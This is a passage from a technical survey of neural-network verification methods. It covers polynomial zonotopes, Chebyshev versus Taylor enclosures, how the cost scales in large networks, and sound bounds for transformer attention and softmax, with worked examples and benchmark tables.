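Kochdumper and Althoff also show how to convert the set described by a Taylor model exactly into a polynomial zonotope. The conversion keeps the polynomial and replaces each coordinate's interval remainder with a noise symbol, so that error can cancel in later linear layers.

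Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use these sets in networks. For each neuron, their method:

1. bounds the neuron's input range [l, u];
2. chooses a quadratic that approximates the activation on that range;
3. applies the quadratic to the polynomial zonotope;
4. bounds the largest difference between the quadratic and the activation, and adds a noise symbol for it.

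For an unstable ReLU, one of their choices is the quadratic u·(z − l)²/(u − l)². In the running example, where both hidden neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], this is the Bernstein curve (z + 2)²/8. It exceeds the ReLU by between 0 and 0.5, so the error radius is 0.25, half that of the best line. With z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, the hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.25 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.125·e1² + 0.25·e1·e2 + 0.125·e2² + 0.25·e3

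h2 = 0.25 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.125·e1² − 0.25·e1·e2 + 0.125·e2² + 0.25·e4

In the sum, the terms in e2 and e1·e2 cancel, which leaves

y = 0.5 + e1 + 0.25·e1² + 0.25·e2² + 0.25·e3 + 0.25·e4.

Bounding each term separately gives [−1, 2.5], and intersecting this with the interval bound gives [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2]. Straight lines chosen separately for each neuron could not give an upper bound below 3, but that limit doesn't apply to curves.

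For sigmoid and tanh, Kochdumper and colleagues usually got smaller errors by fitting the quadratic to ten sample points than by using a Taylor expansion at the centre. To make the error bound sound, they evaluated the difference between the activation function and the quadratic on a fine grid and used bounds on the slope of that difference to cover the gaps between grid points.

Squaring a polynomial with 50 terms can produce 1,275 products, so repeated quadratics soon become unmanageable. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics only in the first two layers and lines after that, and split the input set where necessary. They reported times of 0.16 to 0.43 seconds on five verification problems. Their method was the fastest of 14 methods on one problem, but the tool nnenum was two to six times as fast on the other four.

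### Circuits with uncertain weights

Polynomial terms matter more when the weights are uncertain too. An analog neural network computes with electrical currents in a circuit, and small manufacturing differences change its weights. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) modelled these changes for a circuit that can store 64 different weight values.

They simulated a single neuron and found that two transistor parameters, φ1 and φ2, explain most of the variation. Each weight becomes a polynomial of degree at most 3 in φ1 and φ2, plus a small term φ3 for everything else. All the weights share these parameters, so they don't vary independently. Each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain neuron values, and polynomial zonotopes can keep the resulting products of φ1 and φ2 as polynomial terms.

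The table shows the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly without variation, and the share for which the method proved that the classification stays correct when φ1 and φ2 deviate by up to one, two or three standard deviations (σ). The last two columns give the method's time per input at 3σ and the time for 1,000 circuit simulations.

| Network | No variation | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ | Verification | Simulation |
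|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% | 9.5 s | 5,480 s |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% | 1.2 s | 866 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% | 1.8 s | 29,593 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% | 3.4 s | 84,409 s |

The method also needs 12 minutes to build the weight model, but only once per circuit design. The drop at 3σ may come from circuits that really fail, from loose bounds, or from both.

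To see what the polynomial terms contributed, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary zonotopes, which forced them to limit the weight model to degree 1. The enclosures became much larger in every layer. For one Iris input, the polynomial zonotope was tight enough to prove the correct class, while the ordinary zonotope crossed the decision boundary and was not. They don't report how many other inputs showed the same difference.

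The proofs apply to the fitted model within the chosen parameter ranges, not to every chip. At 3σ, the enclosures contained 97.8% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs on average.

### How far a Taylor enclosure can reach

A Taylor expansion can fail even on smooth activations if the range is wide. A Taylor series converges only at points closer to its centre than the function's nearest singularity, such as a pole, where the function becomes infinite. The singularity may lie at a complex number that no real input reaches. This is why higher orders made the bound worse for 1/(1 + x + 100x²) in the previous section.

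Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, worked out what this means for sigmoid(x/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)). The parameter τ sets how sharply the function switches from 0 to 1. Its denominator is zero at x = ±iπτ, because e^(iπ) = −1. From a real centre m, these poles are at distance

d = √(m² + π²τ²).

The distance is smallest at the switching point, m = 0, where it equals πτ, or about 3.14 for τ = 1 and 0.79 for τ = 0.25. For tanh(x/τ), the smallest distance is πτ/2.

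Xie and Alanwar proved that, at high degree N, a Taylor polynomial can meet an error tolerance only on ranges whose half-width is at most about d·(tolerance)^(1/N). This limit approaches d as the degree rises but never exceeds it. If the half-width is greater than d, the error eventually grows exponentially with the degree. With a tolerance of one in a million and τ = 1, the largest half-width they could certify at the switching point was 1.42 at degree 16 and about 2.4 at degree 48.

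### Chebyshev polynomials

A Chebyshev interpolant of degree N matches the function at N + 1 points in the range [m − w, m + w]. The points are m + w·cos((2k + 1)π/(2N + 2)) for k = 0, …, N, and they are closer together near the ends of the range. The interpolant's largest error is at most 2 + (2/π)·log N times that of the best polynomial of the same degree, a factor of less than four at degree 16.

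For convergence, the function must be free of singularities in some ellipse around the range. The corresponding region for a Taylor series is a disc, which is as tall as it is wide. The ellipse can be as thin as necessary, so a singularity off the real line never rules out convergence. If the nearest singularity is at distance d directly above the centre, each extra degree divides the error by about

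d/w + √(1 + (d/w)²).

This factor is always greater than 1 but approaches 1 as the range widens. For sigmoid(x), it is 2.06 at half-width 4 and 1.08 at half-width 40. Reducing the error by a factor of a million therefore requires raising the degree by about 19 on the narrower range and about 176 on the wider one.

Xie and Alanwar compared the largest errors of all three kinds of polynomial for sigmoid(x) on [−4, 4]. This interval extends farther from 0 than the sigmoid's nearest poles, which are at a distance of 3.14. Those poles alone are enough to calculate the largest Taylor error at degree 16.

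| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 16 | about 15 | 0.035 | 0.0000059 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1,600,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The sigmoid's value lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a Taylor error of 2.1 is already useless. Bernstein errors roughly halve with each doubling of the degree. Xie and Alanwar describe this as one digit per doubling, but this does not match their figures. The last Chebyshev entry is near the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

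A verifier also needs a proven error bound. Xie and Alanwar compute several valid bounds for each activation and keep the smallest. On narrow ranges, the smallest is often 2^N times smaller than the usual derivative bound for a Taylor polynomial of degree N, so even there Chebyshev has a tighter bound, by a factor of 16 at degree 4.

### Tests on controllers and classifiers

Xie and Alanwar isolated the effect of the polynomial by running the same polynomial zonotope program twice, changing only how it approximates each nonlinear function. The main control test used TORA, a benchmark in which a network steadies a cart on a spring by turning a weight. They enlarged the published set of starting states until the enclosure blew up within ten control steps.

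With a sigmoid controller, the degree-4 Taylor version could verify starting sets up to 76.2 times the published width, and raising the degree to 8 did not increase this limit. The degree-4 Chebyshev version reached 102.2 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for the Taylor version and 181 times for the Chebyshev version. These proofs cover a discrete-time version of the system.

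Finishing the run is a weaker result than proving safety. The published safety requirement is that every state variable stays within ±2. The methods tied on it because the system's true motion leaves no margin. The Chebyshev method could prove safety for larger starting sets only when the limit was relaxed to about ±4.

For classification, they trained tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer to separate the three arms of a spiral. They then measured how much of the input plane each method left unproved when both coordinates could change by up to ε. Some of that area lies within ε of the decision boundary, so no method can prove it.

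| Hidden layers | ε | Unproved, Taylor | Unproved, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 58.0% | 52.0% |

They also tested an MNIST classifier with six layers of 200 tanh neurons on 60 digits. The only uncertainties were brightness, which could shift by up to 0.30, and contrast, which could change by up to 30%. Chebyshev certified a larger part of this range than Taylor on all 60 digits, on average 1.12 times as large. When only contrast varied, Chebyshev certified the whole range for 58 digits, Taylor for 52 and interval arithmetic for none. This test needs two noise symbols for the inputs, whereas independent noise in every pixel would need 784, which is too many for the program's format.

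The gap between Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures is much larger for a single layer than for a whole network. On random tanh layers with an input half-width of 6, Taylor enclosures were 45.7 times as wide, but after two to four layers the ratio settled at about 1.3. Xie and Alanwar switched off a common safeguard that replaces a neuron's enclosure with its exact range when the polynomial bounds it poorly. That safeguard can hide the difference in a single layer, though it discards the dependence between neurons.

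### The cost of splitting instead

When using Taylor polynomials, one can split the input set into narrower pieces. Xie and Alanwar tested this on an oscillator whose damping contains the term 1/(1 + x²). For a starting set just smaller than the largest that Chebyshev polynomials could handle without splitting, Taylor polynomials needed two pieces. On larger sets, Taylor needed three pieces when Chebyshev needed two, then four when Chebyshev needed three. Including the failed attempts before each split, Taylor took between 1.4 and 3 times as many runs as Chebyshev.

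On the spiral network with three hidden layers, splitting boxes reduced the unproved area more than switching from Taylor to Chebyshev did. At ε = 0.12, Taylor left 24.7% of the area unproved without splitting, and Chebyshev left 23.6%. Cutting each box in two lowered Taylor's figure to 22.1%, and cutting it in four lowered it to 20.8%.

### Where Chebyshev polynomials don't help

Both versions proved the required property on four control benchmarks at their published sizes, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. The ranges were so narrow that the choice of polynomial made no practical difference.

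ReLU networks don't benefit either, because the kink lies inside the input range and every ellipse around that range contains it. On a ReLU controller, the two versions performed equally well. On separate ReLU layers, Chebyshev did slightly worse, with a performance ratio of 0.85 to 0.89. When the system's equations are themselves polynomials, there is nothing to approximate, and 280 paired runs gave identical results. Sines and exponentials have no singularities at any finite distance, so Chebyshev can extend the certified range by at most a factor of two. In the pendulum tests it gained 7 to 16%.

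The size of Chebyshev's advantage also depends on how tightly the Taylor version bounds its errors. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, Chebyshev handled starting sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor version could on some control problems. After they tightened the Taylor error bounds, the ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22, and the gap on the spiral networks shrank from 10–20 percentage points to 5–7.

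Over many time steps, the wrapping effect becomes the main source of error, because the program stores approximation errors in an axis-aligned box and encloses them in a new one at every step. In tests with a sigmoid that switches the damping, both versions reached the same limit at degree 8 and above. Once the box was about 1 wide, it grew until the proof failed, even though the true set of states was shrinking to a point. A better polynomial can't fix this, because the excess comes from how the program stores the errors between steps.

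## What tracking correlations costs in wide networks

Programs enclose errors in a box to save memory and time, even though this loosens the bounds. Without this or a similar simplification, the expressions keep growing. An affine form gains a noise symbol at every unstable neuron, and a polynomial in many inputs can have millions of terms. The size of these expressions hardly matters for a network with five inputs, but for an image classifier it often determines which methods can run.

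### Counting the coefficients

An MNIST classifier might have 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 200 neurons each and ten outputs. In the worst case, where every pixel varies independently and every hidden neuron is unstable, the affine forms start with 784 noise symbols and gain 200 at each activation layer, reaching 1,984 after the sixth.

| Representation | Numbers stored per neuron in the sixth hidden layer |
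|---|---|
| Interval | 2 |
| Doubleton | 985 |
| Backward linear bounds | 1,570 during the pass, 2 afterwards |
| Affine form | 1,985 |
| Taylor model of order 2 | 308,507 |
| Taylor model of order 3 | 80,931,147 |

The linear methods need little memory here, since the affine forms for a whole layer fit in about 3 megabytes, but their running time is a bigger concern. An ordinary run of this network takes about 360,000 multiplications, and interval bounds take about twice that. Affine forms take about 280 million, nearly 800 times as many as an ordinary run. Backward substitution takes about 240 million, or twice that if it computes lower and upper bounds separately.

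Stable neurons reduce the work of backward substitution more than that of affine forms. If only one neuron in ten is unstable, affine forms still need about 170 million multiplications, because the 784 input symbols remain. Backward substitution can skip the stable neurons and needs as few as 27 million, if interval bounds already show which neurons are stable.

The largest convolutional network in Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) classifies colour images with 3,072 inputs and has up to 32,768 neurons in a layer. If all the neurons in such a layer are unstable, their affine forms have up to 1.2 billion coefficients. Storing these as four-byte numbers takes up to 4.7 gigabytes for one layer and one image.

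Multiplying uncertain quantities can add symbols even faster. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for the inner product of two zonotopes that creates a new symbol for every pair of old ones, one from each zonotope. If each zonotope has 100 symbols, the result has 100 + 100 + 100 × 100 = 10,200.

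### Why polynomials need few inputs

A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) terms, where C(n + k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n + k. With six variables and degree 4, the maximum is 210 terms. With 784 variables, it is 308,505 at degree 2 and about 81 million at degree 3. Storing one such degree-3 polynomial for each neuron in a layer of 200 would require about 16 billion coefficients, or about 130 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

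Squaring one linear expression in 784 inputs already produces 308,505 terms. If the next layer squares the result, the degree rises to 4 and the count to about 16 billion. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have only five inputs, so a polynomial of degree 4 has 126 terms, which helps explain why Kochdumper and colleagues could use quadratics in the first two layers for those networks.

Extra neurons lengthen affine forms but not Taylor models, which put all their errors into one interval. Polynomial zonotopes store polynomial terms for the inputs, like Taylor models, and also a symbol for each approximation error, like affine forms.

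### Order reduction, step by step

Order reduction replaces an enclosure with a slightly larger one that has fewer noise symbols. A common procedure for n quantities has four steps:

1. Score each symbol by adding up the absolute values of its coefficients and subtracting the largest of them.
2. Set aside n places in the budget for a box, and fill the rest with the highest-scoring symbols.
3. For each quantity, add up the absolute coefficients of all the other symbols. These sums are the radii of the box.
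4. Replace those other symbols with n new ones, one for each direction of the box.

The score estimates the loss of precision from boxing a symbol. A symbol that affects only one quantity scores 0, because it moves the point parallel to an axis and a box can represent that exactly.

Suppose the budget is three symbols and the forms are

x = 4·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 + 0.2·e4

y = 2·e1 + 0.5·e2 − 0.5·e3 + 0.1·e4

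The scores are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The program keeps e1 and encloses the rest in a box with radii 1.2 and 1.1:

x = 4·e1 + 1.2·f1

y = 2·e1 + 1.1·f2

The ranges of x and y are still ±5.2 and ±3.1. The bounds become looser only when a later layer combines the two. Before the reduction, x − y was 2·e1 + e3 + 0.1·e4, with range ±3.1. Afterwards it is 2·e1 + 1.2·f1 − 1.1·f2, with range ±4.3.

Repeated reduction brings back the wrapping effect. Suppose each later layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees and the program boxes the f part again after every rotation. The first rotation gives both sides a radius of 2.3/√2, or about 1.63, and each further rotation multiplies it by √2, to 2.30 and then 3.25. The correct radii after the second rotation are 1.1 and 1.2, because two rotations make a right angle. The boxed part therefore grows as fast as it would in interval arithmetic, while the part that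 depends on e1 stays exact.

This matters more when the boxed part is larger. Xie and Alanwar measured the loss on their spiral classifiers, in which each layer of 200 tanh neurons adds about 200 error symbols. When they cut the budget to 128 symbols, the unproved share of the input plane rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the discarded symbols had coefficients close to zero. These classifiers have only two inputs, so the result is weak evidence about a budget that must also cover hundreds of pixels.

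They also tried tilting the box to fit the discarded symbols better, a technique from work on dynamical systems. It never helped, and on an overtrained network it made the result up to 14 percentage points worse. Each approximation error starts out affecting only its own neuron, so an upright box fits these errors exactly and any tilt makes the box larger.

### Why doubletons were too slow

A doubleton limits the number of error terms by enclosing the errors in a box with tilted axes. After each layer, the program multiplies the error directions by the layer's weights and activation slopes. It then computes new axes, usually perpendicular ones, and rewrites the errors in terms of them. For a layer of n neurons, the matrix products and the calculation of the axes each take on the order of n³ operations.

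When a layer grows from 200 neurons to 4,000, n³ rises from 8 million to 64 billion, or 8,000 times as many operations. Even a small convolutional network can have thousands of neurons in one layer, because the layer has a neuron for every feature at every image position. This is why doubletons were too slow even for the small colour-image networks in the 2024 tests by Krukowski and colleagues. They also computed the bounds on ordinary processors and tracked rounding errors, which added to the time. Doubletons are practical in differential equation solvers because these solvers usually handle only a few variables.

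Affine forms can also take n³ operations, since n unstable neurons create n symbols and each must pass through an n × n weight matrix. But in a convolutional network, many of those coefficients and weights are zero because each neuron connects to only a small patch of the previous layer. Stable neurons also add no symbols. The new axes of a doubleton usually mix all the neurons, which removes these zeros. Krukowski and colleagues found affine forms to be orders of magnitude faster than doubletons on large networks.

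### Using fewer variables

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to describe the input set with fewer variables. The MNIST test by Xie and Alanwar used only two, for brightness and contrast. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has at most 15 terms, compared with 16 billion when each of the 784 pixels has its own variable. But the resulting proof covers only images that differ from the original in brightness and contrast.

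The number of inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which one network generates a road scene from five numbers and another estimates the distance to the car in it. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, yet three tools, including the zonotope-based PyRAT, settled all 21 instances. On a set of image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters but 3,072 inputs, the best tool settled only 62.5% of instances. The two sets also differ in their architectures and requirements, so the number of inputs doesn't explain the whole gap.

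Sometimes a benchmark loses this advantage. In MetaRoom, another benchmark in that contest, a camera moves along or turns about one axis, so a single variable describes each change. But the instances give a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values, so a verifier has to prove the requirement even for combinations of pixel values that no camera movement produces.

### Storing only what is not zero

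When the pixels do vary separately, a program can still save memory by storing only nonzero coefficients. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 150,528 inputs, and its first layer has 64 neurons at each of 224 × 224 positions, or 3.2 million in total. Storing a coefficient for every input-neuron pair would take about 1.9 terabytes. But each neuron depends on only a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, so it has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, and the whole layer needs about 350 megabytes.

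The saving shrinks with depth because neurons in later layers depend on more inputs. After two layers with 3 × 3 patches, a neuron depends on up to 75 inputs, and after ten, up to 1,323. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring positions, make this number grow faster. In a fully connected layer, every neuron can depend on every input.

### Batching on graphics processors

Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A verifier can exploit this by stacking the coefficient matrices of many images, or many pieces of one input set, into a single array. CORA does this with zonotopes. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines alpha-CROWN with branch and bound, does it with backward bounds. Batching reduces the running time but not the number of multiplications.

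Memory limits the size of a batch. The larger of the two graphics processors available in the 2025 contest had 24 gigabytes. In the 200-neuron example, the affine forms for one layer take 1.6 megabytes in four-byte numbers, so about 15,000 copies would fit if nothing else used the memory. For the layer with 32,768 neurons, only five would fit.

### Merging similar neurons

Ladner and Althoff shrink the network itself while verifying it. For a given input set, many neurons have nearly constant outputs. Sigmoid neurons often stay close to 0 or 1, for example, and neighbouring pixels of a clear sky have almost the same colour. The method works as follows:

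1. Convert the current zonotope to intervals and use them to bound the outputs of the next layer of activations.
2. Group neurons whose whole output range lies within a tolerance δ of a common value.
3. Remove those neurons, multiply their intervals by their outgoing weights, and add the results to the constants of the following layer.
4. Carry the zonotope through the smaller layer.

Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.98, 1] and [0.99, 1], and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution is 2·[0.98, 1] − [0.99, 1] = [0.96, 1.01]. The program can delete both neurons and add that interval instead, so the zonotope passes through a smaller layer. This is sound, and because the intervals are narrow, ignoring how the two neurons depend on each other loosens the bounds only slightly.

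A binary search finds the tolerance that leaves a chosen share of the neurons. The program starts with a very small share and raises it each time the proof fails, returning to the original network if necessary.

On MNIST networks with layers of 256 neurons and a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel, between 5% and 15% of the neurons remained, and the method still verified all the images tested. On convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, about 10% remained. Ladner and Althoff also measured the effect of a looser tolerance on networks with six layers of 200 neurons and a perturbation of 0.005. The last two columns show what share of the images verifiable with the original network were still verifiable with the reduced one.

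| Tolerance δ | Neurons left, sigmoid | Neurons left, ReLU | Still verified, sigmoid | Still verified, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 55% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 55% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 56% | 100% | 100% |

The tolerance hardly affects the size of the ReLU network, because most of its merged neurons have negative inputs throughout the set. Their outputs are exactly 0, so removing them introduces no error.

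The same idea can compress the input. For a convolutional sigmoid network, grouping similar pixels cut the number of inputs from 784 to 28 on average and the computing time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds on a laptop processor. Larger perturbations leave less to merge because the ranges become too wide to fit within the tolerance.

A reduced network is valid only for the input set used to build it and for subsets of that set, so a verifier that splits the input set can reduce the network once and reuse it for all the pieces. On one ACAS Xu problem, this left 61% of the neurons and cut the time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. An earlier method reduced ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but its output bounds had radii of up to 10¹⁷.

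### The largest networks so far

The 2025 contest gives the best comparison of sizes. The table shows how many claims three tools proved, leaving out the counterexamples they found.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Alpha-beta-CROWN (backward bounds) | PyRAT (zonotopes) | CORA (zonotopes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 7 layers of 250 | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
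| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 61 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 68 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 13 | not entered |

Alpha-beta-CROWN and CORA ran on a machine with the 24-gigabyte graphics processor and 32 virtual processor cores. PyRAT ran on a machine with 64 virtual cores and no graphics processor. The time limit was 100 seconds per instance for the residual networks, which have skip connections between layers. The 18 VGG-16 instances had at most six hours in total. All three tools also split problems into cases, so the counts depend on that splitting as well as on the quality of each bound.

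Zonotopes do almost as well as backward bounds on the fully connected networks but much worse on the residual networks. The counts don't show how much of this gap comes from looser bounds and how much from slower computation.

The VGG-16 result is less general than the network's size suggests. Some of its instances change a single pixel, which requires very few input symbols, while others change all 150,528 pixel values. The totals from Kaulen and colleagues combine both kinds of instance.

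Polynomial methods have been applied to much smaller networks. The MNIST classifier in the brightness and contrast test has about 360,000 parameters and 1,200 tanh neurons. That test and the 2026 study of analog circuits, which included a convolutional MNIST network, used only two or three shared variables.

The largest current language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and millions of times as many as the polynomial-verified classifier. Suppose a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) by 7,000 numbers and reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Each layer then holds 7 million quantities. If all the input numbers can vary, dense affine forms for one layer need 49 trillion coefficients, or about 200 terabytes. If only one token varies, they still need about 200 gigabytes. Both figures exclude the coefficients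 for error symbols that activations add.

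## Bounding attention and softmax

Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks because of their attention layers. A transformer represents each token by a vector (in image models, a token is a small patch of the image), and its attention layers pass information between tokens in four steps:

1. Multiply each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value.
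2. For one token's query q and each token's key k, compute the score q·k/√d, where d is the length of both vectors.
3. Apply softmax, which turns the scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that add up to 1. Weight i is e^(s_i)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).
4. Average the values, using these weights.

The first step is linear, so affine forms represent its output exactly. The second and fourth steps multiply quantities that depend on the same inputs, and the third uses each score several times, so these three steps can cause the dependency problem.

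### Rewriting softmax

For two scores, a and 0, the first softmax weight is e^a/(e^a + 1). If a is in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the numerator by [0.37, 2.72] and the denominator by [1.37, 3.72], so it bounds the quotient by [0.10, 1.99]. The upper bound exceeds 1, the largest possible weight, because it combines a = 1 in the numerator with a = −1 in the denominator. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^a gives 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.27, 0.73].

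With more scores, the same step gives

weight i = 1/(1 + Σ e^(s_j − s_i)), summed over all j other than i.

If the scores vary independently, the softmax weight of s_i is smallest when s_i is at its lower bound and all the other scores are at their upper bounds. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives the resulting formulas, which are exact for each weight on its own.

Attention scores rarely vary independently, because they share a query. Krukowski and colleagues therefore subtract the scores as affine forms before exponentiating. For example, if s1 = 1 + e1 and s2 = e1 + 0.2·e2, then s2 − s1 = −1 + 0.2·e2, which lies in [−1.2, −0.8], so the first weight lies in [0.69, 0.77]. Converting the scores to intervals first would give [−3.2, 1.2] for the difference and [0.23, 0.96] for the weight.

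To get an affine form for each softmax weight, Krukowski and colleagues expand softmax to first order at the centre of the scores and bound the error with second derivatives. These derivatives contain products of up to three weights. Writing each product as a single fraction lets the exponents cancel, but with m scores the denominator can have m³ terms. That many terms is manageable for the ten outputs of an image classifier, where they used the method, but not for attention over thousands of tokens.

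### The error in a dot product

Let entry h of the query and entry h of the key be affine forms with radii u_h and v_h. The product rule for affine forms gives a linear part and an error of at most u_h·v_h. When the d products are summed, the linear parts can cancel, but the error bounds add up to Σ u_h·v_h. If every entry has radius r, the total error bound is d·r², or √d·r² after dividing by √d.

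The table shows how this error alone affects two keys with equal scores, whose weights should both be 0.5.

| Vector length d | Entry radius r | Error in each score | Bounds on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | ±0.04 | [0.48, 0.52] |
| 64 | 0.1 | ±0.08 | [0.46, 0.54] |
| 256 | 0.1 | ±0.16 | [0.42, 0.58] |
| 64 | 0.2 | ±0.32 | [0.35, 0.65] |
| 64 | 0.5 | ±2 | [0.02, 0.98] |

Making the vectors four times as long doubles the error, while doubling the entry radius quadruples it.

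Part of this error is sometimes avoidable. For example, if q = (e1 + e2, e1 − e2) and k = (e1 + e2, e2 − e1), every entry has radius 2, so the rule gives an error of 2·2 + 2·2 = 8. But q·k = (e1 + e2)² − (e1 − e2)² = 4·e1·e2, which lies within ±4. A program can find this tighter bound by adding up the coefficients of each pair of noise symbols over all the entries before taking absolute values. However, 1,000 symbols form about 500,000 pairs, and the program has to repeat these sums for every score.

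Ataei proves that the same kind of excess affects any method that relaxes one operation at a time. Such a method adds up the largest second-order error of each operation, even if no single input produces all of these errors. A simple case is layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by its standard deviation. In the language model GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. If the input can be any point within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original, bounding each coordinate's square separately overestimates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767.

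### When exact bounds are possible

Softmax isn't what makes attention hard to bound exactly. Ataei shows that when the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, a program can find the largest output in a given direction efficiently. Let h_j be the value of token j in that direction. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ e^(s_j)·(h_j − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the program can maximize each term separately and add the results. It then searches for the λ at which this sum is zero. On GPT-2 small, this took a median of 0.13 seconds per attention head, the unit that carries out the four steps above.

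If the query varies too, the problem becomes NP-hard, even with only two tokens that range over boxes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can come within 1/200 of the output's range on every attention head where a score can move by between about 1 and 2.

### Linear bounds and zonotopes for whole transformers

A backward linear method needs a plane below each product and another above it. For x in [x_l, x_u] and y in [y_l, y_u], the product (x − x_l)(y − y_l) is never negative. Expanding it gives the lower plane

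x·y ≥ y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l.

The upper endpoints give a second lower plane, y_u·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_u, and mixed endpoints give two upper planes. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers, uses one fixed plane on each side.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) instead used zonotopes in a tool called DeepT, extending them to input sets defined by a limit on the total or Euclidean size of a change. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that DeepT proved robustness for changes that were, on average, 28 times as large as the best earlier method could handle. DeepT also gave the first proofs for long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

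A fixed plane can give a loose bound. If x and y are the same quantity in [−1, 1], the two lower planes for xy become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, each with a minimum of −3. Their average is the constant −1, much closer to the true minimum of 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) allows any weighted average of the two planes and chooses the weights by gradient descent, much as alpha-CROWN chooses its slopes.

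They tested this on ten sentiment classifiers. Eight had between one and six layers and hidden vectors of 512 numbers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, they changed the vector of a single word and searched for the largest change that provably left the label the same. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the 2020 one. With six layers, it proved that the label would survive changes up to 3.6 times as large, and with TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The first eight models leave the variance out of layer normalization, so they avoid one of the hardest operations to bound.

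### Bounding the weighted average

Bounding each attention weight separately can give a loose bound on the weighted average of the values, which is what later layers use. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of this average for fixed values and independent score intervals. At the minimum, the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting n tokens by value, a program only has to try the n + 1 possible cut-offs between the two groups.

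For example, if three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2 and scores in [−1, 1], the four cut-offs give averages of 1, 0.32, 0.60 and 1, so the minimum is 0.32. Bounding each weight separately gives a looser lower bound of 0.19.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi added this calculation to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. The models marked "full block" also have a feedforward part and skip connections.

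| Model | Change per pixel | Proved with CROWN | Proved with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

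The MNIST rows count only images that the network classifies correctly. The other rows count all images and use the better of the two bounds for each rival label. The Fashion-MNIST model (for pictures of clothing) correctly classified 70.8% of unperturbed images, and the CIFAR-10 model 34.6%.

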